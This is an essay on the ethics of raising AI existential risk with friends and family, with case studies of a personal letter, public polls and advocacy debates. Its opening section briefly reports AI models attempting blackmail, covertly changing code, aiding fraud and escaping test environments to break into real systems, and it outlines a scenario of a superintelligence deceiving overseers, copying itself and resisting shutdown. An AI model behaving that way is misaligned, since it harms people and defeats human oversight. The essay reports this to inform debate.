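# Persuading friends and family about existential risk from AI: norms and ethics

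## The claim and the people who pass it on

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Some of the people who build these systems put the chance above one in ten. Many other researchers think the chance is remote, or that nobody can estimate it well enough to act on. Those who take the possibility seriously have to decide what to tell their parents, friends and partners about it, and how hard to press. Here, an advocate is someone who holds the concern and raises it with people they know, whether or not advocacy is their job, and the listener is the friend, relative or partner they raise it with.

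### Why some researchers expect to lose control, and why others do not

The worry begins with how companies make AI systems. Engineers train a model on huge amounts of data and then reward the behaviour they want. They do not write its goals in by hand, and they cannot yet reliably read them off afterwards. Alignment is the field that tries to make such systems act as people intend, and its results so far are mixed. Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* recounts tests in which researchers at Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, saw leading models attempt blackmail in a simulation, change code covertly and assist with fraud. Anthropic stresses that these were controlled experiments. In July 2026, however, it also disclosed three incidents in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and broke into real computer systems. (Anthropic said that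 the tests deliberately ran without the usual cybersecurity safeguards, and that misconfigured environments contributed.)

The argument next holds that if AI systems come to do most AI research, each generation could build a better one faster than people can check the work. The end point is superintelligence, a system far more capable than the smartest humans. If its goals diverged from human ones, it could deceive its overseers, copy itself and resist shutdown, and it would be better at this than the people trying to stop it. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, expects humanity to lose control permanently if someone builds superintelligence without more robust alignment. In that case, "most people could die", he wrote in a post that Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* quotes. The danger could also come from people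 using a powerful AI that they still control to make biological weapons or cripple infrastructure.

Sceptics attack this argument at different points. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) disputes the self-improvement step. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, he denies that recent results by themselves demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. Others dispute the urgency. Most AI experts in academia and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the species, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. They argue that the forecasts overestimate existing technology and underestimate how complicated the real world is. The word "imminent" matters because prominent advocates fear later systems, and they agree with the 2026 International AI Safety Report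 that today's systems are incapable of causing a loss of control.

Another objection is that the risk is too speculative to guide anyone's conduct. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning AI pioneer, puts the chance of extinction at 10 to 20%. But Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* also quotes him telling CNN that anybody who offers such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Someone can follow the whole argument, find no obvious mistake, and still not want to act on a guess.

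AI researchers' priorities give the sceptics some support. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 of them an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" According to Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, about 3% named existential risk and another 4% named alignment and control, compared with 11% for malicious use and 9% for misinformation. But the researchers were asked for their top worry, not a probability, so one who puts a 5% chance on extinction could reasonably answer "misinformation".

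### p(doom) and timelines

People in the field summarize their view of the risk as p(doom), their stated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The number means little without a time span and a definition of the outcome, and people often leave out both. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, includes both when he gives more than 10% for AI killing all humans within the next decade. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios there is a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", without giving a time span or defining that outcome. Estimates also vary widely. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, says 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

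The most useful figure comes from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose wording *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces. The survey asked how likely it was that progress in AI would wipe out humanity or leave it in a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and set no deadline. Among the 1,321 who answered, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high estimates. When the audience at a public event at Harvard answered an adapted version, the median was around 50%. The wording and the year differed, and the audience was self-selected. An advocate's own circle may be self-selected too, so its views can be a poor guide to expert opinion.

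Two other kinds of figure can cause confusion. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if business went on as usual. "Catastrophic" there could mean a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses, which is terrible but far short of extinction. A listener who asks a chatbot for a second opinion may well get a figure near 10%, judging by *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), which covers 241 models. According to that paper, such answers are not independent judgements. They probably reflect the training data, including published expert polls.

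A person's timeline is their estimate of when AI will be able to do most human work, or more. Timelines are separate from p(doom), since someone can expect such AI within three years and also expect it to go well. They also change quickly. In a 2022 survey, AI researchers gave a median date of 2060 for an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence", roughly machines that outdo human workers at every task. A year later the median was 2047. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), which reports the shift, adds that such surveys may over-represent people who are optimistic about the field and that rewording the question changes the answers substantially. Neither date should carry much weight. Timelines still matter to a family conversation, because someone who expects the next two years to be decisive will talk more urgently than someone who expects the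 decisive years to come around 2050.

### Who the advocates are

For years the people who held this belief formed a small and fairly closed community. They read LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning where much of the argument took shape, or came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by quantitative means and that steered talent and money into early AI safety research. Many chose to work quietly because, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, they feared that public attention might set off a race to build superintelligence. The fear had some basis, since Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller on the subject helped motivate the founding of OpenAI. The community also includes staff at AI companies, and outsiders often find it hard to believe that people would work in an industry they think may kill everyone.

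Campaign groups made their case more publicly. PauseAI organises activists, and ControlAI, a British non-profit, pays for videos. On their own, they reached few people. A protest in San Francisco in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. The videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026, while one paid collaboration with an established creator drew 1.6 million. Some listeners will know the movement from an attack in April 2026, when someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The man police arrested had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's online forum. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence.

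Explaining the idea to outsiders used to take effort. Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic security engineer who now runs a research non-profit, told an audience of video makers in Berkeley that the field's vocabulary meant nothing to ordinary people: "No one will understand you." He learned to do better by talking to strangers in bars, airports and taxis, and telling them plainly that he thought everyone might die. Most of them, he said, wanted to hear more. (A stranger in a bar can also walk away, which a sister at dinner cannot do so easily.)

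Lately the concern has spread to people with no tie to any of these groups. Several of the video makers in Berkeley had previously reviewed books or campaigned on climate, and most were new to the subject. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, of the American left, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, headlined the same Washington event on AI, as Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* describes. Not all of these newcomers fear extinction, and they often care more about jobs or the power of a few companies.

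### September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI earnestly believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

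Within hours Hubinger backed him in public, writing "Jacob is correct here" and "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Much of the coverage stopped there, but Hubinger also called the risk from present models low in the same exchange, according to Hindustan Times' *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'*. Coxon made the same distinction on CNN, where International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes him as saying, "Right now there's no risk of extinction." An advocate who leaves out that qualification changes the claim.

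Some observers thought the affair was marketing, because a product that might end the world must be powerful and Anthropic was weeks from selling shares to the public. Coxon denied it. He had left after four months, two months before his stock would vest, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. That removes one motive for Coxon, but not for Hubinger, who still works for the company. It doesn't show whether Coxon is right.

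The public also heard the numbers differently from the people who used them. Axios points out that inside a lab, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. To outsiders, it sounds like a safety engineer announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of disaster. The outsiders may not have misunderstood. Alarm is a fair response if the 10% is a considered estimate, and a speaker who only means to express uncertainty should say so.

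### What the public believes

Earlier warnings drew less attention. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) shows that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after hundreds of experts signed a one-sentence statement on extinction risk in 2023. By 20 September 2026, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown, according to a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported in The Straits Times (*Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*).

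Other pollsters asked about extinction itself. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) covers a survey from before Coxon's resignation. Politico commissioned one in the week after it, with results in The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed at the end of the month. (The Quinnipiac sample size and dates below come from Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI's Potential Threat to Humanity*.)

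| Poll | Sample (United States, 2026) | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument | 3,008 registered voters, 29 May–3 June | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Politico/Public First, in The Blaze | 2,064 adults, online, 13–15 September | How great the risk is that AI destroys humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant risk, 26% moderate risk |
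| Reuters/Ipsos, in The Straits Times | 1,277 adults, online, four days to 20 September | Whether AI companies have done too little to prevent serious harm to society | 73% worry that they have |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 1,202 adults, 24–27 September | Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |

Most of the difference between the rows could just as well come from the wording as from a surge of fear over one summer. "Likely" is a high bar, but a respondent whose private estimate is 5% can choose "moderate risk", and almost anyone who does not dismiss the idea can agree with "could potentially threaten". The Reuters/Ipsos question does not concern extinction at all, and someone who worries about scams or unemployment can agree with it. Where pollsters repeated a question, the answers changed little. Quinnipiac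 found 53% expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. Majority opinion is also not a reliable guide to whether the danger is real, a point Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* makes about the Politico result.

People can also believe in the risk without caring much about it. In The Argument's survey, only 6% of voters put AI among their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but didn't put AI in their top two. When Quinnipiac asked people which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI agents.

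The Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns on AI, had found the same ordering a year earlier in *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), a survey of more than 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Sixty per cent worried about what AI would do to relationships and 57% about jobs, while existential risk ranked lowest among the public's concerns about AI. In October 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues followed this up by testing 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, who repeatedly picked the most and least compelling of four. Messages about jobs and children did best and messages about extinction did worst. The scores only compare the messages with one another, so a low score does not show that people reject the claim. The test also measured what might move a stranger to sign a petition, and it predates September 2026. Still, an advocate who assumes that a worried-looking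 friend is worried about extinction will usually be wrong.

A listener in late 2026 has probably already heard the claim and may well think it has some merit, but care more about a daughter's job prospects. Informing people of the claim is therefore no longer the advocate's main task. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, urges people who hold the concern to speak up, while critics think such speech sounds close to religion. What an advocate owes the people close to them remains an open question, including whether honesty requires telling them at all and how far the advocate may go in trying to change their minds.

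## Telling, persuading, recruiting and pressuring

A man tells his mother over lunch that he is frightened of where AI is going. He may only want her to know, or he may want her to be frightened too, or to write to a politician. He may go quiet for the rest of the meal if she laughs. His opening sentence may be the same in every case, so she can't tell from it what he wants from her, and he may not be sure himself.

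| Kind of speech | What the speaker aims at | What counts as success | What the listener may do without offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Telling the listener what the speaker believes and feels, with no aim of changing the listener's view | The listener understands | Disagree, or change the subject |
| Persuasion | Bringing the listener to share the belief | The listener comes to believe it | Argue back, stay unconvinced, or decline to have the argument |
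| Recruitment | Getting the listener to act, by giving money, campaigning or changing jobs | The listener acts | Agree with every word and still do nothing |
| Pressure | Making disagreement or inaction cost the listener something socially | The listener gives way | Only comply, since the speaker penalises anything else |

Telling, persuading and recruiting differ in what the speaker wants. Pressure is a way of getting what he wants, so it can accompany any of the three. A man who sulks until his partner agrees to hear him out is pressuring her, even if he only wants her to understand. The consequences of refusing can range from another round of the same argument to the end of the relationship.

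Persuading someone that AI might kill everyone is different from recruiting them to do something about it. People often treat the two as the same because they assume that anyone who believed this would act, but most American voters who think extinction likely still care more about other issues. Two people on the podcast episode *Tristan Harris and Ted Tremper are WAKING UP Humanity to AI Extinction!* judged success differently. Tremper, who produced a documentary on AI, remembers watching it with his father, who said "Wow" and, in Tremper's words, "fully got it". His father's reaction shows that he was persuaded, but not that he would act. Liron Shapira, the host, worried about people who say they are on the team and then go home, where the feeling "kind of dissipates". He wanted them to go as far as supporting a policy for switching AI off.

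Scholars of rhetoric have drawn similar distinctions. In 1995 Sonja Foss and Cindy Griffin proposed "invitational rhetoric", in which the speaker offers a view and decides "to eschew the intent to persuade" (quoted in *The New Work of Composing*). In *Integrity in Rhetoric*, Foss and Griffin (2019) compared it with five other forms by how much freedom each leaves the audience. Conversion rhetoric, which tries to convince someone that one view is better than another, is close to persuasion. Conquest rhetoric aims at winning, and the loser may give in without being convinced. Foss and Griffin think losers often hold their old view more strongly afterward, but they support this with examples such as elections and jury verdicts rather than measurements.

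Reviewers had an early version of this scheme cut from the 1995 essay. One complained that the categories overlapped and that the differences were only semantic. The same complaint is partly right about telling, persuading, recruiting and pressuring, because a single sentence can do any of them. They differ in what the speaker wants and what the listener loses by refusing, which usually become clear only after the listener has answered.

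### Telling them apart

A speaker who is disclosing a view would be content if the listener understood it and still disagreed. LibreTexts' *The Feminist Approach Invitational Rhetoric*, a textbook account of invitational rhetoric, has a similar condition, that the audience is free to reject the view and the speaker is free not to mind. A daughter may wish that her father agreed with her about AI and still be content once he knows what she thinks. Many advocates sincerely expect to be content with disagreement, then find that they aren't when the listener says, "I see why you believe that, and I think you're wrong." What they do next is better evidence of whether they were disclosing than what they intended. A speaker who is recruiting would not be content if the listener agreed but did nothing.

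Mixed motives make it harder to distinguish telling from recruiting. 80,000 Hours' *Feel powerless about AI risk?* advises telling friends, family and colleagues "candidly" about one's concerns, including how one's thinking has changed and how one feels, partly because this may lead somebody, directly or indirectly, to take a full-time role. An advocate who follows this advice could say only true things about her own fear and still be recruiting, and the listener would have no way to know. Merely hoping to change a friend's mind does not seem to spoil a disclosure, since almost everyone who holds a belief would like others to share it. But when that hope determines what she says, to whom and how often, changing the friend's mind has become her aim.

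It also matters whether the speaker returns to the subject after the listener has closed it. Once the listener understands how the speaker feels, repeating it needs some purpose other than disclosure, unless the speaker's own state has changed. A man who told his brother in March that he was worried, and who by September can't sleep, has something new to disclose. Returning to the subject need not be wrong. John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), thought that people may offer advice to an adult and even "obtrude" it on him, so long as he remains "the final judge" of what to do. By that standard, an advocate may raise AI again with a brother who has asked to drop it, but she can no longer say that she is only telling him how she feels.

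It also matters whether the listener faces consequences for disagreeing. Philosophers who write about influence often imagine a scale of pressure that runs from rational persuasion, which applies none, to coercion. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, a doctor makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced, but takes it to stay on good terms. A husband who signs a petition about superintelligence to avoid an argument at home has done much the same. The encyclopedia's list of everyday tactics also includes nagging, guilt, and becoming irritable or withdrawing friendship until the other person gives in.

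Disagreement can strain a relationship even when nobody is applying pressure. Friends who disagree about whether the world is ending may enjoy dinner together less and meet less often. Mill allowed people to avoid company they dislike, though not "to parade the avoidance", and he distinguished the penalties that follow naturally from a poor opinion of someone from those that people inflict as punishment. By that distinction, an advocate whose face falls when her sister shrugs is not punishing her, but one who stays cold until the sister apologises is. The sister may not be able to tell which is happening, and either way her evening is worse, so an advocate who wants to avoid pressuring her has reason to say aloud that the disagreement is all right.

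Mill meant this tolerance to cover conduct that concerns only the person himself. He was much harsher about harm to others, and said that even "selfish abstinence" from defending people against injury deserves blame. An advocate who quotes that line at a friend who does nothing about extinction risk will usually be misapplying it, because someone who doubts that the danger exists isn't abstaining out of selfishness. It fits better when the listener believes in the danger and builds the AI systems anyway. This leaves open whether persuasion without pressure can still wrong a friend, and whether ultimatums and shunning are ever justified.

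### Rosenfeld's letter

George Rosenfeld is deputy director for global catastrophic risks at Coefficient Giving, which funds work on AI safety. At the start of April 2026 he sent his family and friends a letter, which he later posted on the Effective Altruism Forum as *A personal letter on transformative AI*. He explained in the post that he had gone home for Passover and found it "just getting too real" to sit with people he loved and not mention how much he thought might change. The letter is a useful case because he writes carefully and seems to mean well by everyone he addresses, yet he still does three different things in a few pages.

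He begins with disclosure. He writes that his views on AI guide his emotions, decisions, hopes and fears, and that it feels "strange, and lonely, to hold them and not share them" with people he cares about. At the end he says that writing has helped with the loneliness. He therefore had part of what he wanted before anyone replied, which is a clear sign of disclosure. A reader who loves him may still feel some pull to agree so that he is less alone. He doesn't ask for that, and he could have prevented it only by hiding how he felt, which would have defeated the purpose of writing.

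Near the start, Rosenfeld admits that most economists, policymakers and people in general do not take seriously the idea that AI could automate nearly everything within a few years. This too is disclosure, and it makes it easier for the reader to disagree, since an uncle who finds the idea far-fetched learns that many people share his doubt. But Rosenfeld writes that most of these people aren't taking the idea seriously "yet", and that the world doesn't feel "awake" to it. He adds that he was sceptical himself for a long time, until AI repeatedly exceeded his more conservative predictions. This may be an accurate account of how he came to his view, but it is also persuasive, because it presents the uncle's doubt as a stage that Rosenfeld has passed through. Admitting that his view is not mainstream probably also makes him more credible, whether or not he intended that.

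The long middle section of the letter presents evidence. Rosenfeld argues that earlier technologies complemented human work, but AI might do the open-ended thinking too, and then displaced workers would have no other job to move to. He describes a graph from METR, an AI evaluation organisation that measures software tasks by how long they take human experts. The length of task that AI could complete doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and more recently perhaps every four. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from $100 million at the end of 2023 to $9 billion two years later. He warns of deliberate misuse, loss of control, and a few people using AI to seize unprecedented power, though he thinks humanity will more likely than not avoid all three. He also presents some of the best points on the other side, saying that the investment may be a bubble, that AI scored highly on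 tests but had not yet had a huge effect on the world, and that he didn't find it very useful in his own job.

One could call even this disclosure, because nobody can understand why a man is afraid without hearing his reasons. A family that had asked "but why do you think so?" would have wanted most of it. But Rosenfeld also tries to persuade, and does so fairly openly. He answers objections in advance, with a note for readers who have tried a chatbot and come away unimpressed, and he moves from what he fears to what everyone ought to do, writing that "a sensible world would be mobilizing hard and coordinating to slow right down". On the forum he added that he was no expert and that readers shouldn't treat his specific claims as independent evidence. In the letter he put this more gently, pointing to sources "much more knowledgeable than me". The blunter warning would have been more useful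 to his family, who are more likely than forum readers to believe something because he said it.

Rosenfeld then invites readers who feel "persuaded (or even intrigued)" to learn more and form their own views. This gives them real freedom, and he had already told them that it is "very reasonable to be skeptical". But the invitation leaves out readers who are neither persuaded nor intrigued, and the reading list below it leans towards concern about AI risk. The list includes essays on the benefits of AI, and he warns that one book on it is overconfident that superintelligence would kill everyone. However, nothing on it is devoted to arguing that the whole worry is mistaken, and Yann LeCun's disagreement gets a single line in a footnote. A cousin who worked through the list in good faith would form her own view from material that someone else had selected. Adding two good sceptical essays would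 have given readers a better chance to form their own views.

In the same sentence, Rosenfeld begins to recruit. He asks readers to think about what actions would make sense if they became convinced, and to prepare to make their voices heard by talking to people they know, contacting a political representative or working on the problem directly. He mentions that many people without technical training, himself included, have switched into the field quickly, and links to career advice. The "if" softens the request, and a reader may agree with the entire letter and do nothing. Still, a relative who starts reading a letter about a family member's feelings is, by the end, invited to change careers.

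Rosenfeld's text shows no sign of pressure. He attaches no penalty to disagreement and says he may one day cringe at how wrong he was. But we can't tell from the text whether he raised the subject again at a family dinner, or how he reacted if somebody laughed. Writing may have helped, because a relative can take a week to answer a letter or not answer at all. One forum commenter, who had recently "ruined Greek Easter", strongly related.

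### When a private letter becomes a model

Coefficient Giving published the letter on 15 May as *A Personal Letter from George Rosenfeld on Transformative AI*, because it thought more people should be having such conversations. Publication changed a good deal for people who read the letter later, but not for his family, who had received it from him in April. Nothing he has published suggests that he wrote it with a larger audience in mind.

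Some of the change is in the text. In a preface, the publisher adds newer evidence, including a report that Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached $45 billion, and says that progress continues "at a blistering pace". In a new section below the letter, the publisher suggests that people who already know the subject change careers, donate to a fund for AI safety and governance, and apply for Coefficient Giving's own funding for people moving into the field. These suggestions are plainly recruitment, and the publisher deserves credit for keeping them separate from the letter.

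The larger change is in who is speaking to whom. One reader commented that they had "shared with my girlfriend", who thus received an account of loneliness from a man she had presumably never met, passed on by someone who may or may not feel the same way. Rosenfeld's mother learned from the letter that her son was lonely, but a stranger can take his loneliness only as a sign that he is sincere, which supports the argument. The same paragraph was therefore disclosure in April and closer to persuasion in May. Anyone using the letter as a model would do better to borrow its candour and write their own reasons, and anyone who simply forwards it would do better to add a line about what they themselves believe.

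Another letter of this kind was public from the start. In February 2026 the founder of an AI start-up wrote *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026), an essay about job losses "for the people in my life" who don't work in technology. Shumer tells them to pay for the best AI tools, spend an hour a day on them, build up savings and share the essay with someone they care about. He also invites them to follow him on X. He uses the address to loved ones to persuade and recruit, although he may well have meant it. He also treats dissent differently from Rosenfeld. He writes that the debate over whether AI is really improving is "over", and that anyone who still disagrees hasn't used current models, has a motive to play them down or is judging by old experience. This puts slight pressure on friends who disagree, because they must first show that they aren't ignorant or arguing in bad faith.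 Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing Matt Shumer got right*, accepted that AI can now do complex tasks at record speed but called the essay's tone and other conclusions irresponsible.

### Three everyday cases

These cases are invented, and the definitions fit some of them better than others.

An uncle asks his niece, who works on AI policy, how work is. She says, "Busy. To be honest I'm scared, because I think there's a real chance this goes terribly wrong." This is disclosure, because she is answering his question. Foss and Griffin have a separate category, advisory rhetoric, for speech that answers a request, and they think that people who ask for advice have chosen to open themselves to change. Her uncle has only asked about her job, which is a smaller invitation. If he says "Goodness" and asks about her flat, he has closed the subject,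 and ten minutes on doubling times would turn her answer into persuasion. If he says "Really? Why?", she can give him the doubling times and still only be answering his question. The definitions fit this case if one also considers who raised the subject and how much they asked to hear.

A man posts an article about AI risk every Sunday in a group chat of old school friends. Any one link could be disclosure, telling them what he is reading and thinking about. After three months, it is hard to believe that he would be content for them to understand and disagree, because they understood in the first week. A friend who posts football highlights just as often doesn't raise the same suspicion, since he doesn't mind if nobody becomes a fan. The content of the links matters too. *So where's this AI thing going?*, a LessWrong explainer that readers can send to friends, takes an approach its author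 describes as "bitter medicine with just a little sugar". Someone who forwards it with the comment "thought this was interesting" is still passing on a case for alarm.

Checking whether someone raises the subject again after the listener has closed it is a poor test of pressure in a group chat, because hardly anyone there closes a subject. Friends mute the chat or scroll past, and the sender can read their silence as interest. Objecting is also harder than at a dinner for two, because the objector must do it in front of everyone, and leaving the chat means missing the jokes and birthday plans too. So a man who sends links to the group may be exerting mild pressure, even if he would be horrified to hear it called that. He could find out by asking once whether people want the links and offering a separate chat for those who do. If someone has already asked him to stop and he carries on, there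 is little doubt that he is pressuring them.

A woman gives her brother a book for his birthday that argues superintelligence will kill everyone. Unless he asked for it, the present is an attempt to persuade him, because the book's purpose is to convince and she chose it over something he would have liked. Good manners oblige him to thank her, and perhaps to read it, before he has had a chance to say that he would rather not discuss the subject on his birthday. Any present can impose a small burden like this, so it seems unfair to call this one pressure for that reason alone. Much depends on what happens in the following months. No harm is done if she never mentions the book again and he lends it to a colleague unread, but if she asks in March how far he has got, and again in May, she has turned the present into an obligation to read it. She could avoid most of this by writing inside the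 cover that the book explains what she worries about and that he needn't read it, and by giving him something else as well.

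## The arguments for speaking up

The woman who gave her brother the book could argue that, as her brother, he ought to know what keeps her awake at night. She could also argue that he is in danger and she would be wrong to keep quiet about it, or that governments will act only when enough people like him are worried. If she only wants him to know her better, she could tell him about her worry in a sentence. The political argument depends on his becoming worried too, so it gives her a reason to ask him later how much of the book he has read.

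### Candour

The argument from candour has three premises:

1. People who are close need a roughly true picture of what matters most to each other.
2. For some advocates, the belief about AI is one of those things, because it decides how they work, spend and plan.
3. Hiding such a belief leaves the other person with a false picture.

If these hold, silence falsifies the relationship, and the advocate has a reason to speak.

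Kant believed something like the claim about closeness. According to Stohr's *Kantian Friendship* (2022), he thought that ideal friends could reveal their "secret judgments and feelings" to each other in complete confidence. But he also thought that love draws friends together while respect keeps them at a proper distance, so even the best of friends shouldn't become too familiar. Flynn (2007), in *Honesty and Intimacy in Kant's Duty of Friendship*, points out that intimacy may also make people more likely to shield each other by withholding things. A son whose mother is having chemotherapy may decide not to bring up superintelligence that month, and he would probably be right. But reasons like his tend to be temporary, and they rarely justify hiding for years a belief that determines how one lives.

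Someone can also hold the belief without living by it. In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) observed that many people cut the information off from the rest of their minds and live as if the risk did not exist. If such a person never mentions AI at home, they are hiding very little. By contrast, in *It's still up to us in 2027*, Luisa Rodriguez (2026) said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that she would like to spend the next year working normal hours in a normal job and thinking about perhaps having a second child. She won't, because she thinks 2027 could be the last year in which people like her can make a difference. If somebody in her position told their parents only that work was busy, the parents would misunderstand one of the biggest decisions in their child's life.

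Keeping quiet about AI risk is not the same as lying, but it tends to lead to a false answer once someone asks a question. If a couple have put off having children because of AI but tell a mother hoping for grandchildren that they are waiting for a bigger flat, they have misled her about something she cares about. Someone who is terrified but admits only to being "mildly concerned" is also misleading people. A poster on LessWrong once considered saying this, in case people were more receptive to a mild version.

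Candour is a reason to tell friends and family what one believes about AI risk, but not to persuade them. A brother who has heard his sister out and thinks she is wrong knows her as well as one who agrees, so the argument gives her no reason to continue. Rosenfeld gave candour as his reason for writing to his family, though his letter went beyond telling them his views. The argument also applies to few people, since an advocate's dentist can know her well enough without hearing her views on AI.

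### Soares on courage

An advocate can speak up about AI and still hide her real worry behind a milder one. Nate Soares (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects to this in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He thinks many people in AI policy, his particular concern, fear superintelligence but talk to politicians about bioweapons because it sounds more palatable. He wants them to name the real problem plainly and often. He argues that listeners pick up on shame and can often tell when a speaker is holding something back. Courage in his sense concerns what people say and is compatible with good manners. One of his model sentences, addressed to a senator, includes the words "you don't have to agree with me".

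His evidence is mostly about influential people outside his circle. Before publishing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and his co-author Eliezer Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But most people who work in AI declined to comment, and so did most elected officials. Soares also concedes that the political record can support either side. A friend who helped to draft SB 1047, a failed Californian AI bill, thought it might have passed if it had been milder, while Soares thought politicians had mistaken it for the regulation of an ordinary industry. None of this tells an advocate how her father will react. A retired general who dislikes the argument can leave the email unanswered. (The post also asked readers to order the book in advance, so Soares had a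 reason to stress the good news.)

Several replies apply better to conversations with friends and family than to meetings with senators. One commenter agreed that people shouldn't sound ashamed but wasn't convinced that they should always share their concern. Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, warned against treating a contested belief as obvious, because the listener may wonder whether the speaker thinks they're an idiot, and finds it harder to say "actually that's not obvious, why do you think that?" Soares agreed that nobody should pretend. Another commenter noticed that Soares's good examples were all "I" statements, which leave the listener free to disagree.

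Some of his suggestions don't leave that freedom. He recommends asking a dismissive person what they think they know that the Nobel laureates and lab heads don't. Some LessWrong commenters on *A case for courage* objected that other experts aren't worried, or that the content of an argument matters more than who endorses it. In a family, the question would mostly humiliate the person being asked. Another of his model sentences, "On my model, this is your most likely cause of death", could be true of a grandchild but false of a grandparent with a bad heart, even if the speaker's p(doom) is the same for both.

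Honesty can also be a tactic. *How to talk to people about AI threat* calls it an advantage, because the other side has more money to spend on misleading arguments and advocates can win only if the truth is on their side. A sincere sceptic could also claim to have the truth on their side. The argument from candour doesn't depend on who is right, since a daughter can tell her father truthfully what she fears even if she is wrong about AI. She doesn't have to be an expert either. One reader thanked Soares for helping them stop thinking they had to understand everything before saying they were deeply worried.

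Another reply went much further than Soares and called for the courage to label people in the AI industry evil. Others objected, one because a person who wrongly calls someone evil can't just say "oops" afterwards. An OpenAI employee answered that they worked on alignment there because they took the risk very seriously. An argument for honest speech supports telling a cousin at such a company "I think your employer is gambling with our lives," which discloses a belief, but not treating the cousin as a villain at Christmas, which applies pressure.

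### Warning

The argument from warning treats AI like a gas leak:

1. AI puts the listener in serious danger.
2. The listener doesn't know this.
3. The listener can do something with the notice.
4. People owe those close to them notice of any danger that meets these conditions.

Hardly anyone would dispute the duty itself, but each of the conditions is open to doubt. On the danger, the LessWrong post *Consider chilling out in 2028* recalls its author's parents saying that every generation had its looming terror about the end of the world. The reply is that someone who smells gas should say so before anybody has found a leak, but shouldn't claim that the house is about to explode. The post also proposes pausing to reconsider in 2028 if things still seem dire in the same way, and an advocate could include a date like that in her warning. *You will be OK* tells young readers that AI will most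 likely improve most people's lives vastly, but it gives no guarantee. Someone could accept that and still think a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe is worth mentioning.

Listeners are now more likely to have heard the warning already. Jacob Coxon's resignation post had more than 170 million views within about a week, according to Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate*. A sister who repeats the claim at dinner is telling her brother something he has already heard. But he may not know that she believes it herself, and that is most of what is new in her warning. Since he knows her to be sensible, learning this could reasonably affect what he thinks.

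### What can they do about it?

The weakest premise is that the listener can act on the warning. A LessWrong commenter raised this objection with the poster who had considered saying "mildly concerned". Telling everyone about AIDS or groundwater pollution was useful, the commenter argued, because people could stop having unprotected sex or dumping motor oil in the back yard. AI risk is more like nuclear war or experiments that make viruses more dangerous, in that a few people work on it more or less full time and it makes no difference how careful anyone else is. The commenter thought it was fine to recruit more of those people, but that telling a mother-in-law the world is doomed wouldn't help.

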